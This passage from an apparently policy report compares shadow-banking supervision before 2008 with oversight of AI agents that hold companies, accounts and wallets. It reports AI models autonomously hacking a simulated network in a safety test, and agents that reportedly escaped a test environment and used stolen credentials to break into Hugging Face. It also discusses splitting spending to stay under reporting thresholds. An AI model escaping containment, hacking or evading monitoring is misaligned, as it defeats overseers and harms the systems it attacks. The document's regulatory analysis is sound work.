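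In the most embarrassing cases, an agency had both the information and the power to act. Since 1994 the Fed had been able to ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender, but it didn't issue broad rules until July 2008. SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns was heavily in debt and held a great many mortgage bonds, and the SEC's inspector general found that they did little to limit either. According to City A.M., a congressional panel found that New York Fed officials let days go by in September 2008 although they knew AIG was badly short of cash. Even the overall total was nearly available. Pozsar and colleagues calculated their $22 trillion from statistics that the Fed and the New York Fed already collected, and someone there could have done a similar calculation in 2006.

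The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, concluded that the government had ample power to avert the crisis and chose not to use it (Insurance Journal, 2011). HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes its verdict that the Fed was "the one entity empowered to do so and it did not". But the majority also blamed deregulation for leaving shadow banking and derivatives without proper oversight, according to ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector*.

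Only the commission's six Democrats endorsed these conclusions. Three of the four Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, said it was too simplistic to blame the crisis on either too little or too much regulation. They pointed out that large firms had failed in several European countries under quite different rules. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed US government housing policy. This split is a reason to doubt confident claims that better supervision of shadow banks would have prevented the crisis. However, the three Republicans who dissented jointly agreed with the majority that ineffective supervision contributed to AIG's failure. Because it has support from both parties, that finding deserves more weight than either side's general theory of the crisis.

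Supervisors could also have misjudged the danger even with the data, the power and the will to act. According to Pozsar and colleagues, rating agencies, investors, risk managers and regulators all underestimated how far the prices of highly rated bonds would fall together in a crisis. A supervisor with perfect records in 2006 might well have put them into the same mistaken model and felt reassured.

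Even with more data, supervisors have still failed to act. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman with the fairly orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. That contrast seems right for what happened after Silicon Valley Bank failed, but at the time of the failure, Fed supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen a good part of the problem and hadn't made the bank fix it in time.

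### Where the comparison holds

The parts were mostly legal in both cases. There was plenty of mortgage fraud before 2008, but commercial paper, SIVs and credit default swaps were legal, as are LLCs, EINs and crypto wallets. The need to name a crime or a suspect limits access to IRS records, and it would have hindered anyone trying to understand the mortgage chain just as much.

Firms also moved business to where the rules were lighter. Under US rules from 2004, a bank that kept $100 of ordinary loans needed about $8 of capital. If a conduit held the loans and the bank backed it only with a promise to lend, made for up to a year at a time, the bank needed about 80 cents. The bank still bore much of the risk, so the lower requirement came mainly from the change in legal form.

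The operator of an AI agent has similar choices. A self-custodied wallet avoids the identity checks of an exchange, and a US company no longer has to report its owners to FinCEN. But there is little evidence so far that operators choose services to avoid oversight. Manfred's makers wanted publicity, and Meow's customers presumably want convenience. Pozsar and colleagues similarly argue that many independent shadow banks developed because specialists could do some jobs better or more cheaply than banks.

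The strongest parallel is that no one is responsible for overseeing the whole. The problem is worse with agents, because the Fed at least supervised the parent companies of the big banking groups, while no public body has even a nominal duty to look at an agent's company, tax number, account and wallet together. The closest equivalent to a banking group is probably a platform such as Meow, which handles the company, tax number and account, as well as a card. A supervisor who wanted to see several parts at once might start there, but would still miss a wallet that the agent created elsewhere.

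Paech and Cohen (2026) argue for a broader version of the comparison in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They examine six difficulties that financial regulators faced, including the gap between what firms and supervisors knew and the problems of recognising system-wide risk and acting too late. They find substantial parallels in the digital economy, where several of these difficulties are worse because technology changes faster and algorithms are opaque. They think effective oversight would need resources on the scale of the post-2008 reforms.

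The paper is about regulating digital firms in general, so it offers good reasons to study finance but isn't direct evidence about assembled capabilities. The demand for resources is also easier to justify for a whole digital economy than for agents with bank accounts, which haven't yet done any known harm on that scale.

### Where the comparison fails

A financial supervisor can add a conduit's debts to an SIV's, because both are in dollars, and compare the total with the money available to absorb losses. The total may be rough, as the $22 trillion is, but supervisors can track it from year to year. Capability has no common unit, so nobody can add a Delaware company to a wallet and forty hours of server time. METR's measure, the length of a task in human hours, is useful for a single model, but two agents that can each manage a 27-hour task can't necessarily manage a 54-hour task together.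 They may do no better than one alone, or much better if they divide the work well.

Finance also has prices that can warn supervisors of growing risk. For about a year before Lehman failed, lenders demanded higher interest and more collateral for each dollar they lent because they were worried about losing their money. Supervisors could have used that warning without understanding every collateralized debt obligation. But no market price rises when a particular AI agent becomes dangerous.

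Another difference from AI is that firms in the shadow banking chain had promised to support one another. Large banks backed many shadow banks, and the *Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* describes how much of the country came to assume that the Fed would always step in if the banks weren't enough. These backstops spread the losses, but a bank examiner who read a promise to lend to a conduit would learn that the conduit existed. The backstops also made a rescue possible, since the central bank could stop the run by lending.

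An agent's company can usually fail without endangering its bank or its state registry, so there is less reason to fear a chain reaction than in shadow banking. But officials have no comparable links to follow from the agent's card account to its wallet, and an emergency loan wouldn't undo what the agent had done.

Agents are connected in one way, because many of them depend on the same few models and cloud companies. Paech notes that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have both named AI as a possible new source of systemic risk, partly for this reason. If a widely used model had a serious flaw, thousands of agents could go wrong on the same day, much as highly rated bonds all fell together in 2008. This concern is real, but company and card records would be poorly suited to detecting the risk.

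Paech himself thinks digital regulation is harder than financial regulation because digital regulators have no shared aim. After 2008, financial supervisors at least agreed that they wanted a stable financial system. Digital regulators disagree about privacy, competition and free expression, and better coordination can't settle those disagreements. The bodies whose rules apply to an AI agent mostly don't conflict so sharply, but none of them aims to discover dangerous capabilities.

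The most important difference for monitoring is probably that the harm an AI agent can do does not necessarily grow with the money it handles. A financial firm usually had to be large, or owe a great deal, before it could threaten the financial system. AIG's CDO swaps, for example, ran to tens of billions of dollars. Supervisors could therefore reasonably pay most attention to the biggest firms.

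Recent tests of AI models suggest how badly this could work for agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the price fell by about 60%.

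The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public can break into a company for $168. That figure covers only the use of the model, and a criminal would first have to obtain an equally capable model without its safeguards.

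Still, the argument about money holds even if the $168 estimate is far too low. If a real attack cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $16,800, an unremarkable sum for a small software company to spend on computing. The $168 figure is far below the amounts at which US firms must report suspicious payments. A supervisor who ranked agents by spending would put busy trading programs at the top of the list and might never reach the attacker.

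The test also involved no company, bank account or wallet, and the models had no internet access, so it measured what a single model can do with a computer rather than an assembled capability. Some harmful plans would still need a lot of money, for example to hire dozens of people, lease a building or run thousands of copies of a model for months. Those plans would leave contracts, payrolls and large bills, so financial monitoring has a reasonable chance of detecting them. It has much less chance of detecting a cheap attack, for which the company that runs the model probably has the more useful records.

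## Regulating by institution or by function

The company that runs an AI model may have the best records of a cheap attack, while banks and registries have the best records of an expensive scheme, so it matters whom the rules bind. Financial regulators have argued about this for at least thirty years. Institution-based regulation applies rules to a type of firm, such as a bank or an insurer. Function-based regulation applies them to an economic function, such as lending or making payments, whoever performs it. Recent papers usually call these approaches entity-based and activity-based. Most countries use both, so the practical question is which to rely on for a particular danger.

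### Merton's case for functions

The economist Robert Merton made the classic argument for focusing on functions in *A Functional Perspective of Financial Intermediation* (1995). He assumed that financial functions change less over time, and differ less between countries, than the institutions that perform them. He also assumed that competition pushes institutions to change so that they perform those functions more efficiently. Merton listed six functions: making payments, pooling money for large projects, moving resources across time and place, managing risk, providing information through prices, and dealing with problems that arise when one party to a deal knows more than the other.

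If the premises are right, a rule written for banks will become less effective as other firms learn to do what banks do. This had already happened in the United States more than a decade before Merton wrote. US law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, and in the late 1970s market rates rose far above the cap. Money market funds weren't banks, so they could pay the market rate, and they grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to around $220 billion in 1982. Savers wanted a safe place to earn interest on their cash, and most didn't much mind whether a bank provided it.

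An AI agent's operator can switch in the same way. If only banks and exchanges have to identify customers, an operator who dislikes identity checks can use a self-custodied wallet. A functional rule would apply to holding and sending money in general, but somebody would still have to carry it out, and no firm operates such a wallet. Merton's argument explains why rules for banks aren't enough, but not who would carry out a functional rule when there is no firm to do it.

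Regulating by function can also miss problems at a firm that performs several functions. Suppose one company processes payments, lends and sells insurance, and a separate regulator covers each function. Every regulator might be satisfied with its part while the company as a whole runs out of money.

### Twin peaks and the national models

In *Twin Peaks*, a pamphlet that also appeared in 1995, former Bank of England official Michael Taylor proposed another way to divide the work. Britain then had separate regulators for banks, securities firms, insurers and others, although the firms increasingly did one another's business. Taylor wanted to replace the regulators with two commissions, each with a single objective. One would keep financial firms sound and the system stable, and the other would make sure firms treated their customers fairly.

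The best argument for twin peaks is that these objectives need different skills and sometimes conflict. An official trying to save a weak bank may prefer not to publicise how badly the bank has treated borrowers. If one agency has both jobs, it settles the conflict in private and probably neglects whichever job seems less urgent. If there are two agencies, each has a clear task and Parliament can tell which one is responsible for a failure.

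Australia adopted the model in 1998. In March 2001 one of its largest insurers, HIH, collapsed with a shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission found that mismanagement had caused the failure, but also that the new prudential regulator had been slow to act on warning signs. Clear objectives don't guarantee good supervision, though the regulator was less than three years old and may not be a fair test.

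A more basic limitation of twin peaks is that an AI agent could assemble something dangerous while its bank stays solvent and every customer gets what they paid for, so neither regulator would have a reason to object. Australia gives oversight of money laundering to a third agency for much the same reason. But its conduct regulator also keeps the national company register, so one body there holds two sets of records that different bodies hold in the United States.

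The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and economists, published *The Structure of Financial Supervision* a few weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. The report compared the main supervisory systems across 17 jurisdictions.

| Model | What decides who supervises | Where in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The firm's legal status | China, Hong Kong, Mexico |
| Functional | The type of business, whatever the firm's status | Brazil, France, Italy, Spain |
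| Integrated | Nothing, because one agency does nearly everything | Canada, Germany, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland, the UK |
| Twin peaks | The objective: soundness or fair conduct | Australia, the Netherlands |
| Exception | A mixture, with many federal and state agencies | The United States |

The group thought the institutional model was under the most strain because firms' legal labels no longer matched what they did. It found that the functional model could work well as long as the agencies coordinated, which is a demanding condition. It didn't choose any model as the best.

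That caution now looks wise, because countries with the same regulatory structure fared differently in the crisis. Canada and the UK both had integrated regulators, but no Canadian banks failed, while Britain had to nationalise some of its banks. Australia and the Netherlands both had twin peaks, but Australia did well, while the Dutch government had to rescue several large firms. With 17 cases and so many other differences between countries, nobody could isolate the effect of regulatory structure. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that redrawing the boundaries between regulators would, by itself, reveal what agents are assembling.

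### Rules for a combination of activities

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research centre for central banks, have tried to work out when each approach fits. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), by Claudio Borio, Stijn Claessens and Nikola Tarashev, defines each approach by what it constrains. An activity-based rule constrains one activity on its own. For example, a limit on the size of a loan against a house applies to every lender. An entity-based rule constrains a firm's combination of activities, as a bank's capital requirement does by depending on everything the bank owns and owes.

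Whether to regulate by institution or by function depends on where the danger comes from. If a firm's failure would hurt the wider system, officials need to make that firm stronger, and to do that they have to look at all its activities together. If many firms do the same risky thing and could cause trouble without any of them failing, a rule on the activity is more useful. For example, during a run on bond funds, funds that sell the same bonds at the same time can push prices down while each remains solvent.

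The BIS has applied this reasoning to large technology companies. A company might run a shopping site, process its payments and lend to its merchants. It can use sales data to decide who gets loans and use the loans to keep merchants on its site. The slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" suggests giving the company only a payments licence and a lending licence, neither of which covers how these businesses reinforce one another. BIS economists therefore want rules for the whole group as well.

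This is the closest the financial debate comes to assembled capability, because an agent's company, card and wallet also reinforce one another. The BIS argument therefore favours an entity-based approach to agents, but the entity is hard to identify. A technology group has a head office and combined accounts, whereas an agent's facilities come from a bank, a state registry, the IRS and perhaps free wallet software. The only party certain to be connected to all of them is the operator, which may be a single person.

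### Congruent regulation

Andrew Metrick and Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, look for a middle way between the two approaches in *Congruent Financial Regulation* (2021). They start from the problem Merton identified, that some risk moves to other firms when officials tighten the rules for banks. But applying the whole bank rulebook to hedge funds and mortgage companies would be clumsy, because these firms borrow and fail in different ways from banks. Metrick and Tarullo propose *congruent* rules, which put similar constraints on activities that create similar risks to the financial system and differ only where a firm's form justifies it.

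A minimum haircut on repos is an example of regulating by function. If officials set the minimum at 5%, nobody could use repos to hold more than $20 of bonds for each $1 of their own money. The limit would be the same for a dealer, a hedge fund or a structured investment vehicle, so a borrower couldn't avoid it by changing legal form. A bank could still have its own capital requirement, since it also takes insured deposits.

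Congruence is probably the most useful of these ideas for agents, because it requires comparable checks on different routes to the same ability. At present the checks aren't comparable. An agent's owner must show identification to open a bank account through Meow but not to create a wallet, and a new company director must verify their identity in London but not in Ohio. The checks needn't be identical, since a wallet holding $50 hardly needs a selfie and a Social Security number.

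No one is responsible for bringing about congruence. Each US agency works under its own statute, so it can't always copy another agency's constraints. Someone also has to decide whether two activities are similar enough to face the same constraints, and the firms with the lighter rules will insist that they aren't.

### How the Financial Stability Board narrows its search

International officials already monitor nonbank finance by function. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has done so every year since 2011, at the request of the G20's leaders. According to *Shadow Bank Monitoring* (Adrian, Ashcraft and Cetorelli, 2013), the FSB first "casts a wide net", including any entity or activity that might be part of a chain of lending. It then concentrates on four sources of risk: maturity transformation, liquidity transformation, incomplete transfer of credit risk, and borrowing.

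National authorities first add up the assets of all financial firms that aren't banks, central banks or public institutions. They then sort the firms that carry bank-like risks into five economic functions, regardless of the firms' legal names.

| Economic function | Typical example |
|---|---|
| Managing pooled investments that are open to runs | Bond funds with daily withdrawals |
| Lending that depends on short-term funding | Finance companies |
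| Dealing in markets with short-term or secured funding | Securities dealers |
| Helping others to lend | Credit insurers |
| Turning loans into securities and funding financial firms with them | Securitisation vehicles |

In its December 2025 annual report, the FSB (2025) put total nonbank assets at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of global financial assets. They grew 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks' assets. The narrower group of nonbanks with bank-like risks held $76.3 trillion. The second step therefore removes about 70% of the total and leaves roughly 15% of all financial assets, which is still an enormous amount but much easier to monitor.

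Functional monitoring lacks good data on private credit, the area officials most want to understand. Private credit consists of loans that funds and other nonbanks negotiate directly with companies, outside public markets. The FSB reported "severe limitations" in the data. National authorities had to use proxies and market intelligence, and they found private lending in many kinds of firm, including insurers and pension funds. Private credit crosses so many legal categories that it is a good candidate for functional monitoring, but the figures still come from reports designed around types of firm.

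Adrian and colleagues warned in 2013 that data on activities outside regulators' reach may not exist, and that the same term can mean different things in different countries. They also compared the FSB's definition of shadow banking with an earlier one based on how firms fund themselves and whether the government stands behind their debts, and thought the two complemented each other. Still, if specialists can reasonably define a centuries-old function like lending in two ways, nobody should expect quick agreement on what it means for software to acquire resources.

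An AI version of the FSB's method would start by counting the agents that can spend money or control a company, then pick out those with unusual combinations of capabilities. The second step might be feasible. The FSB can take the first step because financial firms have published balance sheets for generations, but no comparable list of agents exists. The FSB's timetable would also be too slow to be useful, since its figures for 2024 came out almost a year after that year ended.

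### Developer, model or use

AI policy has a similar debate over whether rules should target the company that develops AI, a particular model, or what people use AI for. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should mainly target the developer.

Their case against targeting models begins with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, after an amendment, cost over $100 million. The month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that did better on hard problems partly by computing for longer when asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold, so training compute was no longer a good measure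 of what a system could do.

Measuring the computing used in training is also difficult. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart. If a law were triggered by dangerous behaviour instead, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are equally doubtful about regulating how AI is used. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that a small business might have had to complete this paperwork just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Users also can't do much about a model that has learned to deceive them.

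Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This would include only a handful of US companies, and spending changes less abruptly than technology does. They think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank can turn a safe service into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

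One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Proponents of the threshold reply that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that with so few developers, any such split would be obvious. This is convincing for developers but much less so for agent operators, since thousands of them could each own thirty small companies for ordinary reasons.

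The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leading ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and that they have no very good answer for the risks it would leave. Governments might restrict who can possess such models, which would seriously reduce liberty, or spend heavily on making infrastructure harder to attack.

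By June, the agent whose company formed in March was turning stablecoins into dollars and spending the dollars by card on computing. The three targets would catch rather different things in its case.

| Target | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alarming plans or requests on the developer's own servers, if the law required monitoring and reports | An agent on a downloaded model; activity divided among several developers' models |
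| Model | Dangerous skills that testers find in the model | What the agent becomes able to do after it gets a company and money; groups of smaller models |
| Use | Listed uses, such as screening the company's job applicants | General activities that aren't on the list, such as running a company and renting servers |

The developer may have the most complete view of the agent's activities. If the agent runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, the developer's logs could include the request to form the company, the card payments and the instructions behind both. No bank or registry has all of these records. But a rule triggered by research spending only identifies who has to act, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what those developers must look for. Their examples, such as disclosing new capabilities and guarding against saboteurs on the staff, concern the developer's internal affairs.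 Requiring a developer to watch for customers' agents that collect companies and wallets would be a separate decision, and many customers would regard it as surveillance.

They do recognise that danger can come from a combination. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a test alone, while the two together could be a serious risk. They also ask why dozens of small models working in parallel should count as safer than one big one. These are good arguments against testing models one at a time. But the developer in the example owns both models, whereas an agent's company, account and wallet come from firms unconnected to the developer.

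Existing laws regulate a mix of developers, models and uses. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers whose models pass a training-compute threshold and adds duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses and also sets special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the Act, an agent that screens job applicants would usually count as a high-risk use, but one that opens accounts and buys computing power generally wouldn't.

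### US banking agencies and the attorneys general

In April 2026 the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. In the same footnote of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), they also tell banks to apply their general risk management to whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as meaning that agents aren't exempt from supervisors' ordinary expectations. Including agents would have had a limited effect anyway, because the guidance isn't binding and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it would have been useful to apply one of its ideas to agents, which is that banks should assess the risk of their models together as well as one by one, because models can depend on each other or share a bad assumption.

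State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, were more forthcoming. In September, Pape reported that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By October, six people had told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

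The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then partly filled the gap in the April guidance. On 4 November it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new official name for AI. The framework itself applies mostly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Examiners may rank a system by the harm it could do, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely humans watch it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

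That is a sensible functional test, but like the April guidance, it applies only to AI that banks themselves use. Under the framework, examiners are also not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This suits banks, whose main worries are still bad loans, fraud and computer failures, but it is less suited to assembled capability, where the danger may not be to the bank.

On 23 September, between the state examiners' questions and the OCC's framework, 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", among other things (quoted in Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted this with the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

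The letter is mainly about an incident in July rather than finance. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The attorneys general also wrote that outside researchers had found more than 1,200 OpenAI agents working together on more complex projects as early as May. That is worrying evidence that groups of agents need attention as groups. But these agents belonged to a single developer, and there is no sign that they needed a company or a bank account.

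The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the coalition wants in any federal law:

- expert-led federal oversight of safety testing
- government investigations of incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free of pressure for profit
- international cooperation on the pace of development
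- no override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce the federal one

Most of this would bind developers, in line with Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Public investigations might help with assembled capability, because investigators could follow an incident from the model to the bank account. None of the five demands addresses how agents get accounts or companies. Delaware and Nevada were among the signatories, and their legislatures could add a question about agents to company filings without waiting for Congress.

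### Acquiring resources as a regulated function

The remaining option is to treat the acquisition of money, computing power or legal identity as a function in Merton's sense. All three are useful for almost any goal, and will probably remain so after today's services have disappeared. A rule that names Meow or x402 could be out of date within a year, but a rule about an AI system's power to spend money would still make sense.

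Governments already regulate versions of all three, although mostly by placing duties on whoever supplies the resource:

- **Money.** FinCEN's definition of money transmission covers accepting value from one person and passing it to another by any means, so a new technology doesn't escape just because it is new.
- **Legal identity.** The Financial Action Task Force's standards require checks by businesses that form companies for others. The US House voted in 2022 to bring such businesses under the Bank Secrecy Act, but the provision didn't survive negotiations with the Senate.
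- **Computing power.** The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model.

Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of workshops on AI regulation in about 2023, also suggested identity checks for customers who use very large amounts of computing. Like the Commerce proposal, this was mainly about training powerful models, and neither measure would detect an agent that spent $900 on servers.

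Every business acquires money, so a workable category would need to be much narrower. It might cover an AI system that can spend money, rent computers or direct a company without a person approving each step. This borrows the OCC's idea of asking how much agency someone has handed over. The category would include even a crude program that can make purchases, but not one that only suggests them.

Even that would include a shop whose software reorders milk. A spending threshold would exclude most shops, but it would also invite evasion. Toner and Fist recall that the duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones, and expect AI developers to find similar ways around computing thresholds. If the threshold were $10,000 a month, an owner with thirty companies could stay under it by having each company's agent spend $9,000, for a total of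 $270,000. Officials would have to add up spending by owner, which in the United States would require records that only the IRS now has in one place.

A better trigger, based on the BIS argument, would be the combination of capabilities. An operator might have to register only when the same agent, or a group of agents working together, controlled a company, could spend its money without approval and had a self-custodied wallet. This rule would exclude the milk order and include a system like Manfred. It would still depend on operators registering honestly, except where a bank or platform could see at least two of the three capabilities. It would also miss the cheap cyberattack, which may need none of them.

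Writing the definition could be difficult, judging by the record of joint definitions in finance. In July 2010 Congress divided the regulation of swaps between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and told them to define the key terms together. They took two years, although both already knew the products well. For agents, the definition would have to suit bank supervisors, FinCEN, the IRS and fifty states, few of which have staff who can judge what an AI system can do. Congress could set the broad category in law and let one technical body update the details, such as what counts as a person's approval, which probably shouldn't include clicking an approval button 400 times a day.

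## The powers and record of systemic-risk councils

Bank supervisors, FinCEN, the IRS and the states would need a forum to agree on any rule about what AI agents may assemble. Finance already has similar forums in systemic-risk councils, which bring several regulators together to look for threats to the whole financial system. Nobody has a comparable job for AI agents. The US council deserves the most attention because its members have used their strongest power on four companies, and none of those decisions is still in force.

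### How the US council works

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs the council and votes alongside the heads of eight federal agencies: the Fed, three other regulators of banks and credit unions, the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The tenth voting seat is for an independent insurance expert, but the official accounts of the March, July and September 2026 meetings list nobody in it. Five nonvoting members advise the council: the heads of the Treasury's research and insurance offices, and three state regulators, one each for banking, insurance and securities.

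The council's purposes under the act, as quoted in the Federal Register (2026), include finding risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". An AI agent's attack on the payment system would therefore fall within the council's remit even if no bank had done anything wrong. An agent that quietly hired people to do something dangerous probably wouldn't, unless the plan threatened the financial system.

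The council's members can ask regulators for information, point out gaps and recommend new rules to the agency that covers an activity. That agency must adopt the recommended rule or something similar, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. The council can't overrule a refusal. If no agency covers the activity, the council can only suggest a law to Congress.

The stronger power is designation, which puts a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. It requires votes from two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary. With nine members serving, that means six votes, and the secretary can block a designation even if the other eight vote in favour.

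The council can designate a company on either of two legal grounds. The first is that the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The second is that its size, connections or "mix of the activities" could do so, whether or not the company is in trouble. The second ground is the nearest thing in US financial law to a test for a dangerous combination, but GAO found in 2014 that the council had relied only on the first. The second wouldn't cover AI agents anyway, because a company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities, which excludes Anthropic, OpenAI and an agent's small software firm.

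The council can also designate systems that clear and settle payments. Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), a law firm's briefing, reports eight such designations. The designated systems mostly serve banks and traders, and do not include Visa or Mastercard.

### Three councils with different powers

The European Systemic Risk Board, which began work in 2011, brings together the EU's central bank governors and financial supervisors and is chaired by the president of the European Central Bank. It can issue warnings and recommendations to national authorities, EU bodies or governments. Those who receive a recommendation must act on it or justify not acting, a rule known as "comply or explain".

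The European Systemic Risk Board's work on housing shows how slowly a council can move from warnings to recommendations. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about rising house prices and household debt. Three years later, it judged that six of them still hadn't done enough and sent them recommendations. That delay may be tolerable for mortgages but would be far too long for an AI agent's company.

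The UK's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, can direct the country's bank and conduct regulators to use certain tools that Parliament has approved. In 2015, for example, it directed the bank regulator to limit how much large banks could borrow relative to their size. It can make recommendations on anything else. Its voting members are senior Bank officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outside experts.

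The committee's binding powers didn't prevent a crisis outside the banks, even though it had noticed the risk. In 2018 it examined the possibility that pension funds which had borrowed to invest in government bonds would need a lot of cash if bond prices fell. That happened in September 2022. The funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. One UK regulator oversaw the pension schemes, another oversaw the fund managers, and authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg oversaw many of the funds. The committee could direct only one of these authorities, the FCA, and had no approved tool for this problem.

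The FSB covers 24 jurisdictions, but its decisions have no legal force. Its members agree on standards and then report on whether everyone has adopted them. This can work when governments want the same thing, but it has worked less well for stablecoins. According to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report, the board's 2025 review found that countries had applied its crypto rules with serious gaps and inconsistencies, which let firms choose the country with the laxest rules.

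### Four companies and a court case

The US council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. In a memo on the council's latest proposal, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describe how each company lost its designation.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council rescinded it |
| General Electric's finance arm, GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council rescinded it after the company had sold most of its business |
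| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council rescinded it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court overturned it |

GE Capital's history is the best argument for designation. In 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and ask the council to lift the designation. By the time the council agreed, GE Capital had less than half its earlier assets and depended much less on short-term borrowing. The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring argued in 2017 that even the threat of designation discourages firms from becoming dangerous. That is plausible, though GE also had a commercial reason to sell, because investors had disliked its large finance arm since 2008.

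Prudential is harder to explain in this way, because the company had grown since its designation. The council said it had reassessed how policyholders would behave in a crisis and how well state regulators supervised the firm. By then a new president had also replaced most of the council's members. But the case for treating large life insurers like banks had been disputed from the start. Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert at the time of the original decisions, had voted against designating either Prudential or MetLife.

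MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington found three faults in the council's decision:

- The council's 2012 guidance had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, the council simply assumed distress and asked what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its method.
- The council described how MetLife's troubles might spread, but didn't estimate what other firms would lose.
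- It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in a case about power plants, that an agency deciding whether regulation is "appropriate" must normally consider the cost.

The government appealed but gave up in January 2018 under the new administration, so no higher court has ruled on these points.

A council can avoid the first fault by following its own guidance or explaining why it has changed it. The second is more troubling because nobody had the records to make such an estimate for AIG before 2008, so a council that needed one would probably have had to leave AIG alone too.

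A body that tried to restrict an AI agent's operator could face a similar challenge in court. MetLife had published accounts for many years, and its state regulators knew it well. The operator of thirty small companies has no such record, and nobody could estimate in dollars the harm its agents might cause.

### How the council moved the SEC

The council has had more success with persuasion. Its best example is money market funds. These funds promised a full dollar per share to anyone who left, which gave investors a reason to run in 2008. In August 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan to fix this because three of the five commissioners opposed it.

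The council published a draft recommendation that November, which gave the SEC three options. The first was to let a fund's share price move with the value of its investments, so investors would have gained little by leaving first. The other two would have kept the fixed price but made funds hold a cushion against losses, of up to 1% in one and 3% in the other.

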